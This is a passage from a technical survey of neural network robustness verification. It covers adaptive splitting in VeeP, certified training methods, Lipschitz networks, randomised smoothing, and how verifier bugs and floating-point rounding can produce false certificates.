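The first is the speed of the proof, which is the certified width divided by the time it takes:

speed(w) = a·w·exp(−b·w).

On small networks, the time per call hardly depends on the cell width w, so b is close to zero and doubling the width doubles the speed. On larger networks, wide cells trigger extra refinement steps, so the time per call grows roughly in proportion to e^(bw) and the speed peaks at w = 1/b.

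The second is the lower bound on the margin that GPUPoly will return:

margin(w) = c + d·exp(g·w).

Normally d is negative and g is positive, so the bound falls faster and faster as the cell widens. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that both formulas closely fitted measurements from several networks and three verifiers, but neither formula has been proved.

VeeP chooses the width with the highest predicted speed among those with a positive predicted margin. Suppose the fitted margin is 2 − 0.5·exp(2w), which falls from 1.5 at zero width to zero at about w = 0.69. If b is 1, the predicted speed peaks at a width of 1, where the predicted margin is negative, so VeeP chooses a width just below 0.69. If b is 2, the speed peaks at 0.5, and VeeP chooses 0.5 even though a wider cell would probably succeed. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen justify this step by calling both functions convex. The speed function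 isn't convex, but the step still works because the function has only one peak.

Fitting the curves must not require many extra verifier calls, since avoiding calls is the purpose of the method. VeeP reuses the results of its two most recent calls, including failed ones:

1. Run the network on the image at the current end of the certified range. This gives the margin at zero width and takes very little time.
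2. Take the margin bounds from the last two calls. Shift each one by the difference between the zero-width margin now and the zero-width margin at that earlier step.
3. Fit the margin curve, which has three unknowns, to these three points.
4. Fit the speed curve, which has two unknowns, to the speeds of the last two calls.

VeeP has no earlier calls to use at the start, so it takes two small steps of preset size. In one example, it certifies an ImageNet photograph against a brightness change of up to 0.2. The first two steps are 0.0001 and 0.001 wide, and the first predicted step is 0.0028 wide.

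With so few points, the curves can be badly wrong, so VeeP slightly reduces each predicted width, and reduces it further if a smaller cell has recently failed. The width never goes below a minimum, which was 0.00001 in the experiments.

A bad prediction can slow VeeP down but can't produce a false certificate, as long as the verifier it calls is sound. VeeP adds a cell to the certified range only after GPUPoly has verified it, and GPUPoly's proof doesn't use the fitted curves. If the predicted cell is too large, verification fails and VeeP tries a smaller one. If it is too small, VeeP needs more calls to cover the range.

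Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also describe VeeP as precise up to the minimum width, but this claim is weaker. When VeeP cannot verify a cell of minimum width, it stops and assumes that the cell contains a counterexample. GPUPoly is incomplete, so it can fail to verify a cell that contains none.

VeeP can also handle two features at once, such as brightness and contrast. It covers the area with squares, first along one feature and then row by row along the other, and predicts the size of each square from recent and nearby ones. It uses squares because predicting a separate width for each feature would be more complex.

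### How much does prediction help?

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared VeeP with longest-edge bisection and a uniform grid in 14 settings, with 50 images in each. The target was the smallest change for which a grid search had found a misclassified image. No verifier can certify beyond that change, so the percentages below are shares of an upper limit. Each run had 90 minutes on one GPU, except the brightness and contrast runs on CIFAR-10, which had three hours on eight GPUs.

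| Images and network | Feature | VeeP | Bisection | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | Brightness | 100%, 0.5 min | 100%, 1 min | 98%, 4 min |
| MNIST, convolutional | Brightness and contrast | 99%, 26 min | 98%, 35 min | 81%, 77 min |
| MNIST, fully connected | Brightness | 100%, 2 min | 100%, 12 min | 100%, 13 min |
| MNIST, fully connected | Brightness and contrast | 94%, 55 min | 59%, 86 min | 62%, 82 min |
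| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Brightness | 100%, 4 min | 100%, 16 min | 100%, 28 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | Brightness | 100%, 8 min | 100%, 32 min | 89%, 61 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | Brightness and contrast | 96%, 73 min | 49%, 145 min | 30%, 164 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | Hue | 99%, 28 min | 62%, 59 min | 77%, 49 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | Saturation | 98%, 6 min | 100%, 21 min | 96%, 69 min |
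| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | Lightness | 100%, 11 min | 100%, 46 min | 76%, 33 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | Brightness | 95%, 69 min | 59%, 88 min | 59%, 83 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | Hue | 78%, 41 min | 25%, 67 min | 37%, 68 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | Saturation | 97%, 28 min | 79%, 69 min | 71%, 75 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | Lightness | 93%, 65 min | 17%, 83 min | 52%, 71 min |

On average, VeeP certified 96% of the range in 29 minutes, bisection certified 74% in 54 minutes, and the uniform grid certified 73% in 62 minutes. VeeP was the fastest in every setting, although bisection certified slightly more in one.

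Neither bisection nor the uniform grid is clearly better. Bisection certified more in seven settings, the grid certified more in four, and they tied in three. The grid's largest advantage was for lightness on AlexNetTiny, where it certified 52% and bisection 17%, probably because bisection starts with the largest cells. On a large network, each failed call to GPUPoly can take a long time, so the 90 minutes may run out soon after bisection reaches cells small enough to certify.

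Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also tuned the grid's cell size before the experiments. For each neighbourhood, they measured the widest cell that GPUPoly could certify in each of several smaller ranges, then used the smallest of these widths for the whole grid. The grid's running time doesn't appear to include this tuning, but a user without these measurements would have to guess the cell size or spend time finding it. However, a few test ranges can miss the hardest spot, and then some grid cells are still too large to certify.

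A second experiment removed the time limit and covered brightness and saturation on ResNetTiny and AlexNetTiny, again with 50 images each. VeeP was 4.4 times faster than bisection and 10.2 times faster than the grid, so bisection was roughly twice as fast as the grid in this experiment. A coarse grid could certify the first part of a range quickly, but covering nearly all of the range required much smaller cells everywhere.

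The same experiment included an idealised method that always used the best next width. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found each width by exhaustive search and didn't count the search time. VeeP took only 1.2 times as long as this method, so better prediction of single steps could make it only slightly faster.

On two larger networks, ResNet18 and AlexNet, VeeP certified an average of 96% of the range, while bisection certified 44%. This test used ten images per setting, with three hours on eight GPUs, and didn't compare either method with a uniform grid.

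All three methods used GPUPoly and the same encoding of the features, so the differences come from the splitting. But VeeP's developers ran the comparison themselves. In 11 of the 14 settings there is only one parameter, so there is only one range to halve. The results are therefore weak evidence about ReluVal's rule, BaBSB or ReCIPH. The experiments also didn't include rotations or other geometric changes.

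Nor do the results apply to L-infinity balls, in which every pixel value is a separate parameter.

### More lines instead of more cells

Every method so far calls the verifier once per cell. Batten, Zheng and colleagues try to cover the whole range with one call by describing the images more precisely (*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, 2024).

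DeepG bounds each pixel in a cell by one line below and one above. Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side. The lower bound at any parameter value is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. In the three-pixel strip from the previous section, the middle pixel rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the dot moves. A single upper line must pass through or above the peak, so the area between it and zero is at least 2. Two upper lines, t and 2 − t, together match the pixel's value exactly and enclose an area of 1.

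Batten and colleagues find the lower lines much as DeepG does, by fitting lines to samples and then lowering them to allow for the gaps between samples. But they first divide the parameter range into parts, either uniformly or according to the sampled pixel values, and fit one line to the samples in each part. Each line must stay below all samples in the whole range.

This method also splits the parameter range, but only to describe the pixels. A verifier that accepts these constraints has to run only once, and a "robust" result is a proof for every image in the range.

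Batten and colleagues tested this without splitting the range into separate verification problems. They used two lines on each side and Venus, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. On a convolutional MNIST network, the share of certified images rose from 20% with single lines to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 0% to 32% for shifts. The average time also fell, because the tighter description made the verification problem easier to solve. On a small two-layer network, the improvement was small overall, and there was none for scaling or shifts.

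The verifier's "robust" results are reliable here, but its counterexamples may be false. On the two-layer network under shearing, it reported counterexamples for 80% of the 50 images with single lines and certified 26% with two lines. If both tests used the same images, at least three robust images had false counterexamples. Those counterexamples were presumably misclassified images that the loose single-line description allowed but that no shearing produces.

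The method also can't replace splitting in general. The images that satisfy its constraints form a convex set, so for the three-pixel strip, that set includes the misclassified average from the previous section. Neither extra lines nor a complete verifier can exclude that average.

When Batten and colleagues did split the range, the extra lines mattered less. For CIFAR-10 images under rotation and shearing, they used four cells. DeepG had certified 54.2%, Venus with single lines certified 65%, and Venus with two lines certified 66%, so almost all of the improvement came from the stronger verifier. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees in ten cells, the figures were 87.8%, 90.8% and 92.9%.

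### Searching for the worst transformation

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu et al., 2023) presents GeoRobust, which runs the network on transformed images to search for the combination of rotation, scaling and shifts with the lowest margin. It doesn't call a verifier and needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks far too large for the verifiers above.

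The search extends an existing optimisation method called DIRECT:

1. Rescale every parameter range to run from 0 to 1, and compute the margin at the centre of the resulting box.
2. Cut promising boxes into thirds along their longest sides, and compute the margin at the new centres. The old centre remains the centre of the middle third, so that result stays useful.
3. Select the next boxes to cut. A box is promising if its centre has a low margin or if it is large enough to contain a much lower one elsewhere.
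4. Repeat until the search reaches its limit on steps, network runs or box size.

GeoRobust splits adaptively, but it evaluates single images instead of using proofs. It selects more boxes per step than ordinary DIRECT because a graphics processor can evaluate many images at once. On a ResNet50 classifier for ImageNet, it took an average of 2.4 seconds per image with one parameter and 4.5 seconds with four.

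The search comes with a convergence guarantee. If the margin changes by at most K per unit of the rescaled parameters, then after T steps the lowest margin found is within

K·(T + 1)^(−1/n)

of the true minimum, where n is the number of parameters. To get within K/100, this formula requires about 100 steps for one parameter and 100 million for four. The guarantee therefore becomes weak quickly as parameters are added, even though the search is often fast in practice.

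It also doesn't show when the search has gone far enough for a proof, because nobody has computed K for these networks. GeoRobust estimates K from the steepest slope between the points it has tried, uses the estimate to compute a lower limit on the margin, and reports the image as verified if that limit is positive. But the true slope can be steeper between those points. Suppose the margin is 0.5 at every angle from −13.5 to 13.5 degrees, except for a narrow dip to −0.5 between 4 and 5 degrees. After GeoRobust has cut the range into nine equal parts, it has tried only multiples of 3 degrees. Every observed slope is zero, so its lower limit is 0.5, and it would wrongly report the image as verified if it stopped there.

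Wang and colleagues report that GeoRobust verified 66.4% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with 10.6% for DeepG. The percentages aren't equivalent, because DeepG proves that an image is robust while GeoRobust estimates it. In all five MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings, GeoRobust's figure matched that of a dense grid search. This suggests that it finds the worst transformations reliably, but both methods check only separate points and can miss the same narrow range of transformations where the classifier fails.

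A proven upper limit on K would make the method a sound verifier, because the program could subtract the largest possible change within each box from the margin at its centre. For deep networks, however, simple limits such as the product of the layers' norms can be in the millions, and the boxes would have to be correspondingly small.

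## How are networks built so that they can be certified?

The people who train a network can make it much easier to verify, because two networks that give the same answers can differ greatly in how tightly a verifier can bound them. ReluSplitter, a benchmark generator that Ladner and colleagues describe, creates hard problems by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, a neuron whose input z runs from 1 to 3 is always active and outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but it contains two unstable neurons.

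### Why ordinary training gives loose bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss. If d_i is the correct class's score minus the score of class i, then

loss = ln(1 + sum of e^(−d_i) over all wrong classes i).

The ordinary loss depends only on the scores for the training images themselves, so nothing in training keeps the neurons' ranges over the surrounding balls narrow. These ranges can become wide enough to leave many neurons unstable and the bounds loose.

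Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst image an attack finds in the ball around it. This makes a network much harder to fool, but the loss still depends only on single images, so the bounds can remain loose.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, ran a verifier on the first ten images for each of five adversarially trained networks, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier certified no images for any of the networks. Yet on one of them, trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images. Ten images are too few to show that a network has no certifiable images, since the verifier would fail on all ten about one time in twenty even if it could certify 26% of the test set, but all five networks gave the same result.

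### Training on interval bounds

Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the loss. For each wrong class, interval bound propagation gives a lower bound on d_i over the whole ball. The interval loss uses these bounds in place of the scores at the image:

interval loss = ln(1 + sum of e^(−lower bound on d_i) over all wrong classes i).

The cross-entropy loss rises whenever a d_i falls, so the interval loss is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball. An attacked image gives only a lower bound on that worst loss.

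The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how far apart these values can be. Its margin is 2.75 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). At the centre the margin is 2.75 and the loss is 0.06. The true minimum margin of 0.75 gives a loss of 0.39, while the interval bound of −1.25 gives 1.50.

Training can reduce the interval loss by making the weights smaller. Halving the weights into both neurons raises the interval bound from −1.25 to 0.75, enough for a certificate. Training can also reduce the loss by making neurons inactive. If the constant in each neuron falls from 0 to −2, both neurons output zero throughout the ball and the margin is always 2.75. This fits what *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports, that certified models have fewer active neurons.

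Both changes also make the network less sensitive to the differences between images that it needs to tell classes apart. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network trained with the interval loss classifies 67.49% of unchanged images correctly, according to figures that Melis and colleagues collected. Their adversarially trained network reaches 88.67%.

Training on interval bounds can also be unstable, so it usually starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually. Kaulen and colleagues note that the original method needed hundreds of passes over the training images to do this. Better starting weights and normalisation between layers later shortened the process.

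*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that the loosest relaxations have worked best for training, because they are relatively smooth and continuous. CROWN is a tighter method, but its slope rule can make the bound jump. For ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 0.99, the rule chooses a lower slope of 0, which gives a lower bound of 0. If the upper end rises to 1, the rule chooses a slope of 1 and the bound drops to −1. Training makes small changes to the weights, and here a tiny change makes the loss jump, which doesn't happen with interval bounds.

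### Mixing attacks with bounds

The most successful recent methods combine adversarial training with interval bounds. They train on a loss that may be lower than the worst loss in the ball, and use a stronger verifier for the proof after training.

SABR computes interval bounds on a small box inside the ball. For a chosen λ between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Run an attack to find a bad image in the ball.
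2. Move that image, if necessary, to the nearest point within (1 − λ)·ε of the original image.
3. Draw a box of radius λ·ε around this point. The box lies entirely inside the ball.
4. Compute the interval loss on the small box.

A smaller box gives narrower intervals, but the loss no longer covers most of the ball.

MTL-IBP is simpler. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define it as a weighted average:

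loss = (1 − α)·(loss at the attacked image) + α·(interval loss).

The table applies these losses to the two-neuron network, assuming that the attack finds the worst point, (1, 0).

| Training loss | Margin in the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.75, at the centre | 0.06 |
| Adversarial | 0.75, at the attacked point | 0.39 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.75 and −1.25, averaged after computing the losses | 0.50 |
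| SABR, λ = 0.25 | 0.25, interval bound on the small box | 0.58 |
| Interval | −1.25, interval bound on the ball | 1.50 |

The mixing weight α sets the balance between accuracy and ease of certification. At α = 0, MTL-IBP is adversarial training, and its networks are hard to certify even with a complete verifier. At α = 1, it uses only the interval loss, which makes its networks easy to certify but lowers standard accuracy. De Palma and colleagues explain that the best α is larger when the verifier used afterwards is less precise. They also found that a mixed loss closer to the true worst-case loss doesn't necessarily produce a better network.

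Melis and colleagues trained with a similar loss on TinyImageNet, varying the weight α on the interval loss from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once α became too small.

Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. In CC-Dist, by De Palma, the new network learns to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial part of MTL-IBP with a loss that trains the new network, given an attacked image, to match the class probabilities the teacher assigns to the unchanged image. These probabilities give the new network a finite target, whereas the usual adversarial loss keeps falling however large the margin grows.

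### How much do the newer methods gain?

The figures below come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss | 67.49%, 55.99% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 26.77%, 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 52.71%, 35.34% | 30.58%, 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 35.97%, 27.73% |
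| CC-Dist | 81.55%, 64.60% | 55.13%, 35.52% | 43.78%, 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

At the two smaller radii, mixing in attacks gave much better results than the interval loss alone. At 8/255 it raised standard accuracy by about 4 to 7 percentage points, but certified accuracy hardly changed. AD-CERT's certified accuracy at that radius is 0.56 points higher than that of the plain interval loss, a difference of 56 of the 10,000 test images.

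Differences of this size may reflect tuning rather than better methods. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, it certified 59.80% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. But De Palma's original CC-Dist network certified 64.60%, only 0.60 percentage points less than AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved their CC-Dist result.

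Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy, where neither can improve without lowering the other. They found that earlier papers had often tuned their methods poorly and that recent progress was smaller than those papers suggested, especially at large radii. No method was best in every setting. SABR generally did better when high standard accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates.

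### Six networks and their timeouts

For the 2026 verifier competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and its wide version has larger layers. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
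|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The first network beats AD-CERT on both standard and certified accuracy, although it was trained with a loss from 2023. Its certified accuracy of 66.04% is the highest at 2/255 in either table, and the wide network's 28.35% is the highest for TinyImageNet. AD-CERT is still slightly ahead at 8/255.

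At 2/255, the wide network may be more robust than the ordinary CNN-7, even though the verifier certified fewer of its images. Depending on how many of the timed-out images are robust, the robust share is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the ordinary one. The timeouts for all six networks add up to almost 35 days of computing, but the results still don't show which of these two is more robust.

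The larger radius produces fewer timeouts, which is possible because the networks are different, each trained for its own radius. Enlarging the ball for a given network makes it harder to verify.

One reason is that more images are easy to reject at 8/255. The CNN-7 misclassifies 43% of the images even when they are unperturbed, so these require no search. About 20% are classified correctly but are neither certified nor timed out, which means they have counterexamples, compared with 11% at 2/255. An attack can often find these counterexamples quickly.

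This doesn't explain the whole difference. Of the images that the verifier either certified or left undecided, it timed out on 9.1% at 2/255 and only 3.6% at 8/255. The networks trained for 8/255 are probably also easier to bound. At that radius, training with MTL-IBP yields hardly more certified images than training with the pure interval loss, which suggests that good certified accuracy there requires a network with tight interval bounds. For AD-CERT, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is similarly smaller at the larger radius, 0.9 percentage points at 8/255 compared with 3.3 at 2/255.

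### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

Another approach changes the neurons so that a certificate follows from the network's design. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replace the weighted sum and the ReLU with an L-infinity distance. For inputs x1 to xn, a neuron with stored values w1 to wn and constant b outputs

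u(x) = max(|x1 − w1|, …, |xn − wn|) + b.

For example, with inputs 0.2 and 0.9, stored values 0.5 and 0.4, and b = 0, the differences are 0.3 and 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5.

If every input changes by at most ε, then each difference changes by at most ε, and so does the largest one. The neuron's output therefore changes by at most ε, however many inputs it has. The same argument applies to every later layer, because its inputs have also changed by at most ε. A network with this property is called 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm.

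To certify an image, a program runs the network once and computes the margin, without relaxing or splitting anything. A perturbation of size ε can lower the correct class's score by at most ε and raise a rival's by at most ε, so the margin falls by at most 2ε. The network is therefore robust at every radius below half the margin. A certificate for 8/255 needs a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063.

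Zhang and colleagues prove that, despite this restriction, these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Training them is harder because only the input with the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so the gradient is zero for all the others. The training method therefore uses a smoothed approximation.

The best results came from a hybrid that puts a small, ordinary two-layer network on top of the distance neurons. In 2021 it certified 35.42% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 33.38% for the previous best method. The hybrid's result is close to what certified training of ReLU networks achieves in 2026.

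Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, a later 1-Lipschitz design, has a standard accuracy of 54.84% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, well above every ReLU network in the tables. Relative to those networks, it does much worse at small radii, with certified accuracies of 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. This may be because the design limits the network's sensitivity equally at all radii, while certified training can constrain the network less when the radius is small.

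### Why Euclidean certificates shrink in this norm

Many Lipschitz networks instead limit how fast the scores change with Euclidean distance, also called L2 distance. Their certificates cover a ball in that norm. Such a ball also contains an L-infinity ball, but a much smaller one. If all d values of an image change by ε, the L2 distance is

√(ε² + … + ε²) = ε·√d.

A certificate with L2 radius r covers an L-infinity radius of only r/√d, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3072, so √d is about 55.4. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 then requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and 2/255 requires 0.43.

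Researchers usually test L2 networks at radii smaller than 1.74. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares such networks on CIFAR-10 at radii of up to 108/255, or about 0.42. At the largest radius, an earlier network called AOL has the best certified accuracy, 49.0%. This result also guarantees 49.0% accuracy at an L-infinity radius of about 1.95/255, where certified training reaches at least 66%.

Attacks show a similar weakness at larger radii. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a network with an L2 guarantee and a standard accuracy of 81.6%. Under L-infinity attacks, its accuracy is 68.8% at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255, so no verifier could certify more than 21.0% of the images at the larger radius.

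### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes an L2 certificate possible for almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. The noise for each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the share of noisy copies in the winning class is at least p, the result can't change within an L2 radius of

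σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, note that this method works for arbitrarily large networks, because it treats the classifier as a black box. The guarantee is probabilistic, however. A program has to estimate p from samples, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. It also applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier's answer on a single image.

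To certify 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, p must be at least 0.99975. With σ = 1, a p of 0.96 is enough, but that much noise hides most of the image when pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

A better formula can't remove this problem. Consider a classifier that checks only whether an image's average pixel value is above a threshold. Averaging 3,072 independent noise values reduces their standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.009. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 of these smaller standard deviations below the image's average, so that 99% of noisy copies pass. Darkening every pixel by 8/255 lowers the average by 3.48 of these standard deviations, so only about 12% pass and the majority vote changes. Any certificate based only on the 99% share and this noise must also hold for this classifier, so it can't cover 8/255.

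Three papers from 2020 prove more general limits. As Zhang and colleagues summarise them, smoothing can't achieve useful certified accuracy beyond an L-infinity radius of the order of 1/√d when the input dimension d is large. These limits apply to certificates that use only how often each class appears under noise, so a method that uses other information about the network may do better. They don't show that the smoothed classifier is vulnerable. They also leave out a constant factor, so they don't by themselves rule out certifying a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

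How much this matters in practice depends on the images. SPLITZ improves on ordinary smoothing by limiting the sensitivity of the network's first layers and adding the noise after them. The next table converts its L2 results to L-infinity, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1 and 150,528 values per ImageNet photograph.

| Images | L2 radius | L-infinity radius covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
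| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.071 | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 43.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 1.0/255 | 38.6% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 23.9% |

Smoothing does poorly on MNIST compared with AD-CERT, which certifies 98.53% of the images at a larger radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 at about 2/255, smoothing comes close to the best certified training. It probably falls well behind at 8/255, because its certified accuracy drops by 20 percentage points when the L2 radius rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and certifying 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74.

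On ImageNet, smoothing appears to be ahead, even after the conversion. The best earlier deterministic result that De Palma and colleagues cited in 2023 was a certified accuracy of 9.54% at 1/255, on a reduced-size version of the dataset. The comparison is rough because the image sizes and networks differ and smoothing gives a weaker guarantee. Smoothing can use much larger and more accurate classifiers because it only has to run the network, while a verifier has to bound every layer.

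## Can a certificate be wrong?

A verifier that is sound in theory can still issue a misleading certificate. Its code may contain a bug. Its proof may assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. Or the proof may be correct but establish a different property from the one the user wanted.

### Correct proofs of the wrong property

Units are an easy source of error. Suppose a network first divides each pixel value by 0.25, the standard deviation of its training images. A ball of radius 8/255 around the rescaled values then covers changes of only up to 2/255 in the original pixel values.

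Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls an input robust if the network gives every nearby input the same class, whether or not that class is correct. By this definition, a network that labelled every picture "cat" would be robust on every input. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only certified images that are also classified correctly.

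For two benchmarks in the 2026 verifier competition, a proof establishes less than the benchmark's name might suggest. One tests an object detector, and a proof shows only that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the object. The detector could still draw extra boxes around things that aren't there. The other covers camera movement, but its example radii are only 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. A certificate for small changes to each pixel can also mislead a user who is worried about tilted cameras.

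Verifiers in the competition read the property from a file in the VNN-LIB format. According to Ladner and colleagues, the format's first version had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

### Bugs

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) report finding a bug that produced false proofs in a popular verifier, which they don't name. A verifier must rule out every wrong class, but one routine in this program returned only the result for the last class it checked. If an attacker could get a cat classified as a dog but not as a lorry, and the routine checked "lorry" last, it could report "robust". The bug appeared only with a certain setting and order of classes,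 and the developers have since fixed it.

Comparing verifiers doesn't always expose such errors. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no other tool found a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench* that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

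The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Its answers may all be correct, but there was no way to confirm this in the competition. The benchmark's creators had already removed most images with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

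### Rounding in a deployed network

Computers commonly run networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart.

Consider a network with one input x. The correct class scores ReLU(x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000, and its only rival always scores 0.01. In exact arithmetic the large constants cancel, so the margin is x − 0.01. The margin is at least 0.01 on the ball of radius 0.02 around x = 0.04, so an exact verifier correctly reports "robust" for exact arithmetic, but the deployed network, which rounds, behaves differently.

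| x | Exact margin | Correct class's score in 32 bits | Margin in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0625 | 0.0525 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |

At x = 0.03, the sum 1,000,000.03 rounds to 1,000,000, so the value of x is lost. The network classifies the original input correctly but misclassifies another input inside the certified ball.

Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations, so when the verifier computes a lower bound of 0.0000001, the true bound may be negative. A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or by calculating with exact fractions. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU.

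Murray studied certifiers that use a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin can change with Euclidean distance. They certify an image if its margin is greater than L·ε. L usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, which might leave enough room for rounding errors. Murray tested this on a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness.

The verifier issued false certificates for ordinary networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A search found counterexamples at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to matter in practice. At the usual test radii, a search restricted to images whose pixel values are whole brightness steps found no counterexamples to the certificates for test images.

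An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a large constant to each neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the example above. The certifier's L did not change, and each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

| Images | Euclidean radius | Constant added | False certificates found | Share of certificates |
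|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

A larger L can't solve this because the score in the one-input network jumps from 0 to 0.0625 as x passes 0.03125, and no finite slope limit can account for a jump. Murray's certifier therefore keeps L for the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. The margin must exceed L·ε by enough to cover the rounding error.

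The new check rejected every certificate for which the searches had found a counterexample, and it took milliseconds per image. It certified only slightly fewer images than the exact-arithmetic check, except on CIFAR-10, where the gap was larger. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network closed most of that gap. GPUPoly, the verifier that VeeP calls, also allows for rounding, but in 32-bit arithmetic its allowances were so large that it certified almost no images on four of five networks.

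These results cover Euclidean balls and fully connected networks, but rounding also affects L-infinity verifiers. Murray notes that earlier work had already found false certificates from complete verifiers. Complete verifiers analyze the network exactly, so they have no margin to absorb rounding errors.

### Gaps between cells

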